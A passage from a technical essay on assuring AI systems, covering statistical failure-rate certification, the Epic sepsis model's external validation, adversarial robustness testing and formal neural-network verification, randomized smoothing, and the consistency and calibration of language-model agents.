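Whether each software version can drive enough miles to show that it is safer than human drivers depends on how common the outcome is. A fleet that drives 20 million miles between updates would have about 75 injury crashes at the human benchmark rate and about 13 at Waymo's rate, so each version could establish its own advantage. At the benchmark rate, the fleet would have about four serious-injury crashes, and a version with none would just about pass a 95 percent test. But human drivers would have only about 0.2 deaths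 over the same distance, so even a version that was twice as deadly would probably have none before the next update replaced it.

Engineers can also model the failure rate across versions, treating each update as a repair. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) does this for 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when test cars in California left autonomous mode. The rate per mile driven fell at Cruise and Pony AI and stayed flat at Zoox. Waymo's rate seemed to fall slightly, but the decline was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for more month-to-month variation than chance alone would produce.

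Such a trend can show that updates have helped on average. It can't rule out a single bad update, and Butler and Finelli showed that it can't establish very low failure rates either. They fitted a trend to a program whose failure rate dropped steadily as programmers removed faults. If that trend continued, reaching the aviation target would require removing 23 faults, and testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last one.

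### Test scores and hospital wards

Hospitals can directly check whether a model's test scores carry over to use by comparing its output with what happened to the patients. A well-known case is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, provided the model to hundreds of hospitals. Epic reported in its documentation that the model's AUC (the ranking measure used for the pneumonia detectors) was 0.76 to 0.83.

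In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18 percent). Only 843 of those stays involved sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 that did.

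The problem was probably that the Michigan cases differed from those used to develop the model, both in the patients and in the definition of sepsis. It wasn't opacity in the technical sense, because the model was a form of logistic regression, which converts a linear model's score into a probability, although Epic kept the details private.

A test score also depends on when the predictions are made. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) tested the Epic model again, on about 77,000 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing, after also excluding predictions made once clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis. Part of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from the doctors' tests and prescriptions, which were in the record. Correct labels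 would not have revealed this if the test set included predictions made after clinicians suspected sepsis.

Recalls give broader but cruder evidence. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) covers 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by November 2024, and links 60 of them to 182 recalls. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. Many of the recalled devices had reached the market without published testing on patients.

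These numbers show that authorisation didn't always catch faults that soon became apparent in use. They don't give a failure rate, because a recall can concern a cable or a display rather than a model, and a device that nobody uses will never be recalled. Pan and colleagues likewise point out that incident reports in general can be turned into rates only when somebody also records how much people used the system.

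### What an average leaves out

The sepsis results also show that accuracy can be a poor measure of usefulness. The model classified about 80 percent of the stays correctly, with 843 correct alerts, 6,128 false alarms and 1,709 missed cases. A useless program that never raised an alert would have scored 93 percent, because only 7 percent of the patients had sepsis.

Accuracy gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed case. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring risk instead, defined as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. Suppose one model errs in 2 percent of cases with an average harm of 1 unit, and another errs in 0.5 percent of cases with an average harm of 100. The second model is more accurate but has 25 times the risk (0.5 against 0.02). An estimate of average severity can be unreliable if most errors are harmless and a few are disastrous, because an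 ordinary test may include none of the disastrous ones.

Averages hide differences between groups in road data too. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end crashes. The overall reduction of 82 percent doesn't show this difference.

Testers can set a separate limit for each group, but they have to know which groups to check, and they need much more data. In a random test set of 15,000, a group that makes up 1 percent of cases has about 150 examples, so its margin is ten points instead of one. To get a one-point margin in each of 20 groups, with 95 percent confidence in all 20 at once, testers need about 30,000 examples per group, or 600,000 altogether.

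### Certifying a black box by sampling

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators base approval on this kind of statistical limit. They argue that laws such as the European Union's AI Act require high-risk systems to be safe without stating an acceptable failure rate or a way to verify one. Under their proposal, a public authority would set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. The developer would then have to show by sampling that the system stays within the limit.

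Much of this is sensible. The decision about how much risk to accept becomes public and separate from the measurement. Testers don't need the model's parameters, and a second team can repeat the test to check the certificate. Levy and Perl also require a new test after every material update, which is consistent with the argument about resetting the count.

Testers choose images that the model classifies correctly, make many slightly altered copies of each, and record the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. They check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), transforming the scores first if necessary. From the fitted curve they calculate how often the model would choose a wrong answer. They then average the results over the images and use Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin of error.

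Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an emergency braking system and aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. They report no measurements for this example, and the limit looks out of reach. Testers would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples to get a margin of one in a billion from Hoeffding's inequality at 99 percent confidence. At a million images a second, that would take about 73,000 years. The zero-failure rule needs far fewer samples, about 4.6 billion, but each one would have to be an independent draw from the conditions of use with a correct label. The samples would also have to represent hours of driving, since the limit is per hour.

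Testers can fit the bell curve to a modest number of scores and read off the probability of an extreme one, but they would have no data to check the fit at the extremes. A one-in-a-billion score lies about six standard deviations from the average. Suppose one alteration in a million makes the model behave completely differently. A sample of 1,000 altered images would include no such alteration 99.9 percent of the time, and the scores could still fit the curve well. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

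They cite tests in which the method came close to exact answers, for example estimating 94.44 percent where the true figure was 94.61. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but the 0.17-point error is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

The procedure starts from images that the model already classifies correctly, so it measures only how often small changes turn a right answer into a wrong one. A braking system that missed one pedestrian in ten in unaltered images could still receive a good score. An authority would also need the error rate on unaltered images from an independent test set.

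Sampling is practical for less extreme limits. To show with 99 percent confidence that a model fails on fewer than one input in 1,000, testers need about 4,600 random cases without a failure. An authority could reasonably ask for that evidence before a hospital used a model to sort scans that doctors will also read, but it would not be enough to approve an unsupervised braking system.

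## Robustness: testing and proving that small changes do no harm

Levy and Perl's method estimates how often a small alteration to an image makes a model err. Many robustness researchers ask the stricter question of whether any alteration of a given size can cause an error. A person who wants to fool the model needs only one such alteration, even if it is one in a billion and hardly affects the error rate.

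Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, define this property for a single input. Let x be an input whose correct class is y, and let the model f give every class a score and choose the class with the highest. The model is locally robust at x, within distance ε, if

f chooses y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The inputs x′ within distance ε of x form the perturbation set. If f puts one of them in a different class from x, that input is an adversarial example. The maximal safe radius of x is the largest ε for which the perturbation set contains no adversarial examples.

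Researchers measure the distance between the two inputs, ‖x′ − x‖, in several ways. The seven-parameter network from the discussion of opacity, with output weights of 1 and −3, outputs yes as long as its two inputs add up to more than 0 and less than 1.5. The whale question has the inputs 1 and 0. If ε limits the change to each input separately, both can rise by almost 0.25 before the output changes, so the radius is 0.25. If ε limits the two changes added together, the radius is 0.5. With ordinary straight-line distance, it is about 0.35. All three figures describe the same network, so a radius means little without its perturbation set.

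For images, a common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Each photograph has 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 255, and the usual perturbation set lets every value change by at most 8, which people can barely see. The set contains about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions of one photograph. It usually leaves out the same photograph shifted one pixel sideways, because the shift changes values near the edges of objects by far more than 8. It also leaves out an example from Kwiatkowska and Zhang, in which turning a single pixel green makes a network classify a red traffic light as green.

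The size of the set of allowed changes matters as much as its shape. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the accuracy of one kind of network under attack ranged from 46.95 percent to 11.48 percent across four sizes of change. *Auto-ART* (2026) finds that testing with several measures of distance reveals failures that testing with only one misses.

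### Weather, attackers and broken equipment

For disturbances that no attacker chooses, such as rain, fog and camera noise, engineers mostly need to know how accurate the model is in each condition and how often the condition occurs. They can estimate both by sampling.

An attacker chooses the change after studying the model, so only the worst case matters. The change can be physical, as in Kwiatkowska and Zhang's example of a speed-limit sign on which somebody had modified the digit 3. For a language-model agent, it might be a rephrased request.

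Faulty equipment can change a model's input, as when a row of camera pixels goes dark. It can also change the model's parameters, for example through a damaged memory cell, so the model in use is no longer the one engineers tested.

Most of the research covers a narrow version of the attacker's problem. *Science of Safe AI* points out that attacks on vision systems in the literature usually keep the changed image within a fixed numerical distance of the original, while disturbances in practice come from rain, fog and objects that people have altered.

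### Testing with damaged images and with deliberate search

A corruption benchmark is a standard test set that a program has damaged in known ways, such as blur, fog, sensor noise or heavy compression, usually at several strengths. Testers run the model on every version and report its accuracy for each kind of damage. D'Amour and colleagues used a benchmark of this kind, and changing the contrast lowered the accuracy of the larger BiT networks much less than that of ResNet-50. Better models can therefore be much more robust to this kind of damage, though it still affects them substantially.

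These tests are easy to run and repeat, but they cover only the kinds of damage on the list. Simulated damage can also differ from real damage. For example, real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and a program that lays the same grey haze over a whole photograph doesn't reproduce that. If developers train a model on the same kinds of damage used in the test, a high score may not carry over to kinds that nobody simulated.

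Good results with random noise are also poor evidence that a model can withstand an attacker. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of a photograph's 3,072 values, each scaled to between 0 and 1, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who shifts every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction moves the score by about 0.96. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.017, or 55 times less. That ratio is the square root of the number of values, so it grows with the size of the image.

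To find harmful changes, testers use a program that works much like training but adjusts the image instead of the model's parameters. It calculates whether a small increase in each brightness value would raise or lower the model's error, then moves each value slightly in the direction that raises it. If a value ends up more than 8 away from the original, the program moves it back to the limit. *Auto-ART* takes up to 100 such steps, each of size 2. Many researchers now use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The model's robust accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly both in their original form and after every attack.

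An ordinary network scores about zero on this test. The main remedy is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout training and teach it the right answers for the altered images. Among the CIFAR-10 models in *Auto-ART*, one from 2020 has a robust accuracy of 43.21 percent and one from 2023 has 70.69 percent. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 98 models tested in the same way, and the best reaches 75.28 percent. Robust accuracy has improved, but the best model still fails on about a quarter of the photographs when an attacker may change each value by 8.

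### What robustness costs in accuracy

Robust models tend to be less accurate than ordinary models on unaltered images. Papers on robustness rarely give an ordinary model's accuracy for comparison, so Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, while the best ordinary model classifies 99.5 percent correctly, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes.

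Some of that gap comes from comparing different designs. Where Bunzel could find the accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same design, the robust version was less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on the much larger ImageNet collection and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Bunzel could match 184 robust models to an ordinary model of similar design, and only two were more accurate than their counterpart, each by about 0.4 points. Robust models are probably less accurate partly because they have to ignore any pattern that an attacker could erase, including faint patterns that help to classify images.

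Whether added robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on the use. A model that reads scans inside a hospital may never face an attack, and patients would then suffer the extra errors for very little benefit. Robustness is easier to justify for a camera that reads road signs, since anyone can put a sticker on a sign.

### When a search finds nothing

Robust accuracy measured by attacks is an upper limit on the true figure. A successful attack proves that the model isn't robust at that image, but a failed one may have missed a harmful change. When an image has 3,072 input values, a harmful region half as wide as the perturbation set in every direction takes up about one part in 10⁹²⁵ of the set, so random sampling would practically never find it.

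Searches that follow the slope of the error do much better, but features of a model's design can unintentionally block them. If a model rounds its inputs, for instance, its output stays flat between one step and the next, so the slope is zero and gives the search no direction, although the weakness is still there. When researchers re-tested published defences with AutoAttack, nearly all proved less robust than the original papers had reported. Repaired versions of KataGo likewise withstood existing attackers but lost to new ones.

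*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of such searches. One set of 60 tasks used networks whose makers had deliberately hidden harmful inputs from slope-following search. A simple tool that relies on this kind of search found none of them, while the competition's overall winner found 45. Ordinary training may rarely produce weaknesses this well hidden, but testers can't tell from a failed search alone whether it has.

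Searching for violations is more convincing when a network has few inputs. The tool SobolBox searches widely and, if it finds no violation, reports that the property holds, although this isn't a proof. On collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, it gave that answer 115 times and was right every time. But the organisers penalised it for two wrong answers on another task that also had only five inputs.

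### Proving a limit for two neurons

A proof covers the whole perturbation set at once. Consider a network with two ReLU units, or neurons, and two inputs that each lie anywhere between 0 and 1:

y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, follows the possible range of each number through the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, as does the second's. Adding the two ranges gives y ≤ 2, which neither proves nor refutes the requirement. The limit is loose because the method treats the neurons separately and so allows both to output 1 at once, which is impossible.

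Splitting the problem into cases removes the slack. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second neuron outputs 0 and y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first neuron outputs 0 and y equals x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every possible input, so y ≤ 1 and the requirement holds.

There is also a cheaper method, which replaces each neuron by a straight line that is never below it. When a neuron's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the upper line as

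relu(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

Here l is −1 and u is 1, so the line is (z + 1)/2. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. The x's cancel, leaving y ≤ 1 without any splitting. But the lines are too high in the middle. When x₁ equals x₂, the true output is 0, but the limit is still 1. In a network with many layers, such gaps can build up until the limit is useless.

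A verification method is sound if a property holds whenever the method reports that it does. It is complete if it always reaches a definite answer. Interval arithmetic and linear bounds are sound but incomplete. Splitting the problem into cases makes a method complete but requires more computation.

### Why exact answers can take so long

A neuron is undecided if its input could be positive at some points in the perturbation set and negative at others. Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases. The two-neuron example has only two cases that matter, but 300 undecided neurons can produce up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A wider perturbation set usually leaves more neurons undecided, so it is harder to prove that large changes do no harm than to prove the same for small ones.

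Good tools avoid checking most of the cases individually. They calculate straight-line limits first and split a neuron only if those limits don't settle the question. They then recalculate the limits for each half and skip the cases inside any half that the new limits settle. The competition's best tools work this way and run on graphics processors, which handle many cases at the same time.

In the worst case, though, no known method avoids exponential growth. Katz and colleagues, and later Sälzer and Lange, studied the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network has any input that leads to a forbidden output. This problem is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed input quickly shows whether it leads to a forbidden output, but a fast general method for finding such an input would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

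*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows the link to those problems by turning any logical formula of a standard type into a network. The formula is a list of clauses, each satisfied if at least one of three statements is true. One layer of the network represents the statements, the next outputs 1 for each satisfied clause, and the last adds up the results. With 50 clauses, the output can reach 50 only if some combination of true and false statements satisfies all of them. A program that could always find the network's highest output quickly could therefore also quickly determine whether any such formula can be satisfied.

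This describes the hardest cases, and many practical ones are much easier. Ladner and colleagues included 100 networks built from logical formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools settled every one.

### From collision avoidance to image networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system in which engineers replaced a lookup table with neural networks, became the standard test for these methods. It has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice, such as a strong left turn. In 2017, Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to check ten properties. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks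 took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

The 2026 competition used 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three tools settled all of them, many in a few seconds. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found a violation in the other 47. The tools report the exact encounter that causes each violation, which engineers can use to decide whether the network or the property needs to change. Ordinary testing can also find violations, but it could not have proved that the property held in the 139 cases.

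Verification now works on some networks larger than the few thousand neurons still sometimes given as its limit. The competition's winner proved all 18 properties for VGG16, an image network with 138 million parameters. Some of these properties allow only a few pixels to change, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed, so the parameter count overstates the achievement. A better example is a network with 3.6 million parameters that sorts small photographs into 200 classes. The winner proved 139 of 200 properties for this network and found violations of another 38. The winner's developers had chosen the cases themselves, but they left out the easiest ones.

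A network's design affects how hard it is to verify more than its size does. Two small vision transformers, with about 70,000 parameters each, were much harder. The winner proved 61.5 percent of their 200 properties, for changes of at most 1 in each brightness value. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the selection had removed nearly all cases with a known violation, so the test was unlikely to expose a false proof. No tool proved any of the 45 properties for road-sign networks that store most of their parameters as +1 or −1, and the winner found violations of 36. Several tools had no trouble with networks that had up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs.

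Developers can train networks to make their robustness easier to prove. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained this way and report their certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool proves local robustness. The table compares four of these networks with the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey.

| CIFAR-10 model | Evidence | Largest change per value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under change |
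|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust in Bunzel's survey | Attacks failed | 8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Trained for proof | Proof | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Trained for proof, wider | Proof | 8 | 57.7% | 34.6% |
| Trained for proof | Proof | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Trained for proof, wider | Proof | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% |

Models that can be proved robust to changes of up to 8 are currently much less accurate. A model that misclassifies more than four in ten ordinary photographs would be a poor choice for a safety-critical task, even with solid proofs for the others. Results for changes of up to 2 are better, but they are limited by computing time. The wider network is more accurate than the narrower one but has a lower certified accuracy, because the tool ran out of time on 14.3 percent of its images, against 6.6 percent for the narrower one. If the tool had proved all the unfinished cases robust, the wider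 network's certified accuracy would be slightly higher, at 74.6 percent against 72.6.

Each of these proofs covers one photograph and small changes to it. The share of a random test set that a tool can certify is a statistical estimate of the share it could certify among new photographs, and it depends on the same assumptions as any other test score.

The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one answer in the main part that the organisers counted as incorrect or without a valid counterexample. The winner had one such penalty, and another tool had 955, mostly because of a late programming error. Many methods also treat the network's calculations as exact, but the installed network rounds the result of each one, so a proof with almost no margin may not hold for the network in the aircraft. An authority that relied on a proof would therefore need evidence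 about the tool and the hardware as well.

### Randomised smoothing

Another approach, randomized smoothing, gives a guarantee for networks of any size because it doesn't require analysing their parameters. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) describes it as building a new classifier from an old one. To classify an image, the new classifier makes many copies of it, adds random noise to each, runs the old model on all of them and returns the most frequent answer.

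Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the old model gives the most frequent answer for a share p of all possible noisy copies. The new classifier's answer then can't change within a straight-line distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of the bell curve lies. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

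The formula comes from considering the worst possible old model. Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. This does the most damage if all the copies with other answers lie beyond a flat boundary directly in the path of the move. The share of copies with the original answer then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. The share falls no further for any other old model, so it stays above one half, and the answer stays the same, as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

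When brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 is enough to cover changing one value from black to white. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, it allows each value to change by only about 5 on the scale from 0 to 255. For VGG16, whose images have 150,528 values, it allows a change of less than 1. Mohapatra and colleagues cite proofs that the standard version of the method cannot avoid this shrinkage with image size if the classifier is to stay accurate. They get larger radii for some measures of distance by also estimating how quickly p changes as the image changes.

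Engineers cannot run the model on every possible noisy copy, so they estimate p from a sample. If the model gives the same answer for 1,000 copies, they can be 95 percent confident that p is at least 0.997, which gives a radius of 1.37. If it gives the same answer for 100,000 copies, the radius is about 2.0. Testing a hundred times as many copies therefore increases the radius by less than half. In either case, there is still a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

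The guarantee also applies only to the new classifier, so the system in use has to add the noise and take the vote for every image. That takes time, so the method seems better suited to a medical scan that can wait a minute than to a car's camera. Noise with a standard deviation of half the brightness range also hides a lot of detail, and the old model must still recognise the image. Less noise makes that easier but reduces the radius in proportion.

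### Parameters that are slightly off

All the proofs so far assume that the model runs with exactly the parameters stored in its file. Wurm lists several reasons why it might not. Radiation or a deliberate attack can flip a bit in memory. Analogue chips store each parameter as a physical quantity that varies from one device to another. Developers also round parameters to fewer digits to make a model run faster.

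Allowing for such errors means treating the parameters as unknowns, along with the input. A network with two layers, one neuron in each and no ReLU, has the output θ₂θ₁x. If the parameters are fixed at 2 and 3, the output is 6x. Engineers can check properties of networks like this quickly, even large ones, because every step multiplies an unknown by a constant. If the parameters are uncertain too, the output is a product of three unknowns, and each further layer adds another.

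Wurm proved that checking whether some combination of errors leads to a forbidden output is then as hard as checking whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers. Researchers believe this is harder than any NP-complete problem. The result applies even to networks without ReLU, for which the ordinary question is easy. Better hardware wouldn't remove the difficulty, because the proof still works when the permitted errors get smaller as the network grows.

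The theorem describes only the worst case, and it applies only to networks that use some stored parameters in two places, as image networks commonly do. Wurm leaves open the case of exactly one wrong parameter, so the theorem doesn't show how hard it is to check for single faults such as the loss of one weight, which made Llama-7B produce gibberish.

Engineers can still calculate safe but loose limits by following ranges through the network, as in the two-neuron example. But they can't add the parameters as extra unknowns to today's exact tools, which rely on every parameter being constant. In practice, they protect the memory with error-correcting codes and duplicate equipment, which Wurm considers consistent with the theorem.

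### Requirements without a formula

Every proof needs a property stated mathematically, and some useful properties are available in that form. The aerospace company Collins supplied the competition with networks that estimate how much working life is left in an aircraft part. One kind of property requires the estimate to move in the right direction when certain sensor readings change. Seven tools settled all 62 of the company's properties, and 17 of those properties turned out to be false.

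The requirement "recognise a pedestrian" has no formula. As *Science of Safe AI* notes, properties that concern the meaning of an input usually can't be written as equations. Engineers use local robustness instead, which is a much weaker requirement. Even if they proved that changing brightness values by up to 8 each never makes the model miss the pedestrian in any of 10,000 photographs, the model might still miss a pedestrian who isn't in those photographs.

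Proofs can also cover more natural changes if somebody can describe them with a few numbers. In one set of competition tasks, a camera moves through a scanned room. The winner proved 93 of 100 properties, but the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre. In another set, one neural network draws the view from a taxiing aircraft, given its position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings, and a second network uses that view to steer. The tools treat the two as one large network, so a proof can cover a whole range of positions. Nine tools settled all 60 tasks. Their proofs apply only to the pictures that the first network draws, so ordinary testing is still needed to check whether those pictures resemble a real taxiway.

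AI systems have become very good at proof, and in 2026 they wrote machine-checked proofs of major mathematical theorems. Two researchers also used an AI coding assistant to build Vibecheck, the runner-up in the verification competition, in two months. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part, against 3,164 for the winner, and received no penalties. The need for expert labour is therefore becoming a smaller obstacle. AI could also help reduce false answers from verification tools, either by writing tools whose soundness a computer has checked or by making each tool produce a proof that an independent program can check. The competition doesn't require such proofs yet, though its organisers want it to.

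Two obstacles would remain even with a perfect prover. The first is the length of the proofs. Proving that no input breaks a property is a co-NP-complete problem, so if a widely held conjecture in computer science is correct, some true properties of networks have no short proof. It is unclear how often this affects networks that people want to certify, but the rapid progress on ACAS Xu is a reason for some optimism.

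The missing formula is the more serious obstacle. A computer can check whether a proof establishes an exactly stated theorem, but it cannot check in the same way whether a formula captures what people mean by "pedestrian". *Science of Safe AI* suggests that language models could help draw out requirements, and they may well produce better formulas than engineers have so far. But people would have to judge any such formula by trying it on pictures and counting its mistakes, and a detector proven to match the formula would make the same mistakes.

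## Predictability: whether failures repeat, give warning or can be foreseen

A model that makes mistakes can still be part of a safe system if people know when to expect them. Pilots fly with magnetic compasses that read wrongly during turns, because every pilot learns when to ignore the compass. Predictability is the degree to which people can know a model's successes and failures in advance. They might know from repeated runs, from the model's own confidence, or from somebody else's forecast. Engineers have to measure these separately, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time with full confidence is repeatable but gives no warning.

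### Two agents that are right nine times in ten

An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, such as an airline's booking system. Suppose agents A and B each complete 90 percent of their tasks. An ordinary accuracy test can't distinguish them, even if A fails the same tenth of tasks every time and B has a 90 percent chance of success on each attempt at any task.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the difference by running each task several times. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is

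(2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A therefore scores 1, and B scores (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64.

Researchers also compare the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts (pass@*k*) with the chance that all *k* attempts succeed (pass^*k*). For A, both are 90 percent however large *k* is. With five attempts, B has a 99.999 percent chance of succeeding at least once but only a 59 percent chance of succeeding every time.

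A is usually easier to assure, because the result of a test also holds for the next run. If A completes a task once, it will complete it again, and if it fails, engineers can investigate the failure and avoid giving it that task. If B completes a task five times in a row, it still has a one-in-ten chance of failing the sixth time. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that a fixed and identifiable set of failures allows targeted debugging and guardrails.

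The choice between A and B depends on whether A's failures are identifiable. If the tasks are new and nobody can describe A's failure set, an operator faces a one-in-ten chance of failure on each task with either agent. B may then be the better choice, because running it several times and taking the majority answer can reduce errors. If B's runs are independent and its answers are yes or no, the majority of three runs is right 97.2 percent of the time and the majority of five runs 99.1 percent. Repeating A doesn't help, because it gives the same wrong answer every time on a task it fails. But voting works only if the system can collect several answers before acting, so it can't help after an agent has already done something like cancel a flight.

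Rabanser and colleagues want their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but the consistency score partly depends on it. An agent that is 90 percent accurate can't score below 0.64, while one that is 60 percent accurate can score as low as 0.04, and one that always fails scores 1. Running each task only a few times also inflates an erratic agent's score. With five runs per task, B would score about 0.71 on average, and an agent that succeeded or failed by coin toss would score about 0.2 instead of 0.

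### Why the same request gets different results

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable next word, but its output can still vary because of rounding. Servers process many people's requests together, and the order in which the hardware adds numbers can depend on how busy it is. Different orders give slightly different rounding. When two words are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model picks, which may change the rest of the output and, if the model is running as an agent, the actions it takes.

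*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports how a small coding agent's results varied across 128 tasks, each attempted eight times, four in each of two sessions. The agent failed 83 tasks every time, solved 10 every time, and had mixed results on the other 35. The total number of successes barely changed between sessions, with 103 out of 512 runs in one and 97 in the other.

The agent's overall score and most of its individual results were very repeatable, but mainly because it consistently failed. Of the 45 tasks it solved at least once, it solved only 10 every time. On the other 35, it succeeded in 120 of 280 runs, or 43 percent, so a user who saw it solve one of those tasks would have learned little about whether it would succeed on the next attempt.

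Much stronger models have a milder version of the same problem. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each built from one original. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single attempt, and in every family they got at least one of four attempts right. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and variants, they averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4.

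Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model with a 97 percent chance of success on each of four independent attempts would get all four right only 89 percent of the time. The questions are also harder for models than randomly chosen easy questions would be, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong in four attempts. Even so, these models clearly could do the tasks, and a user who relied on them for a long series of such tasks would run into failures.

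Across the 18 models, the gap between the rate of succeeding at least once and the rate of succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model to 80.1 for the least consistent. Extra reasoning before answering helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

Companies have begun to publish consistency scores too. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions on a data analysis test correctly on all five attempts. Its accuracy on a single attempt would be about 91 percent if every question were equally hard for the model and the attempts were independent, but only 62.5 percent if the model were perfectly consistent. These two cases call for different remedies,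 so it would help if companies published single-attempt accuracy as well.

### Confidence as a warning

Even an erratic model can be useful if it gives warning of its errors. Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, with no sign of doubt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

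Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. An image classifier outputs this probability with each classification, while testers usually ask an agent to rate its chance of success after it finishes a task. Testers commonly measure how good these numbers are in three ways.

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. To measure calibration error, testers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers.

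Discrimination is how well a confidence score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This is the same measure as the AUC of the pneumonia detectors, applied to whether the model's answers are correct.

The Brier score combines the two. If *cᵢ* is the confidence in answer *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the Brier score is the average of (*cᵢ* − *yᵢ*)². Lower is better, though Rabanser and colleagues subtract the score from 1 so that higher is better. Exaggerating confidence makes the expected score worse. If a model has a 70 percent chance of being right, a confidence of 70 percent gives an expected score of 0.21, and a confidence of 99 percent gives 0.294.

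The table compares three imaginary models, each of which gets 70 out of 100 answers right.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 99% for every answer | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.294 |
| 90% for right answers, 40% for wrong ones | 0.19 | 1 | 0.055 |

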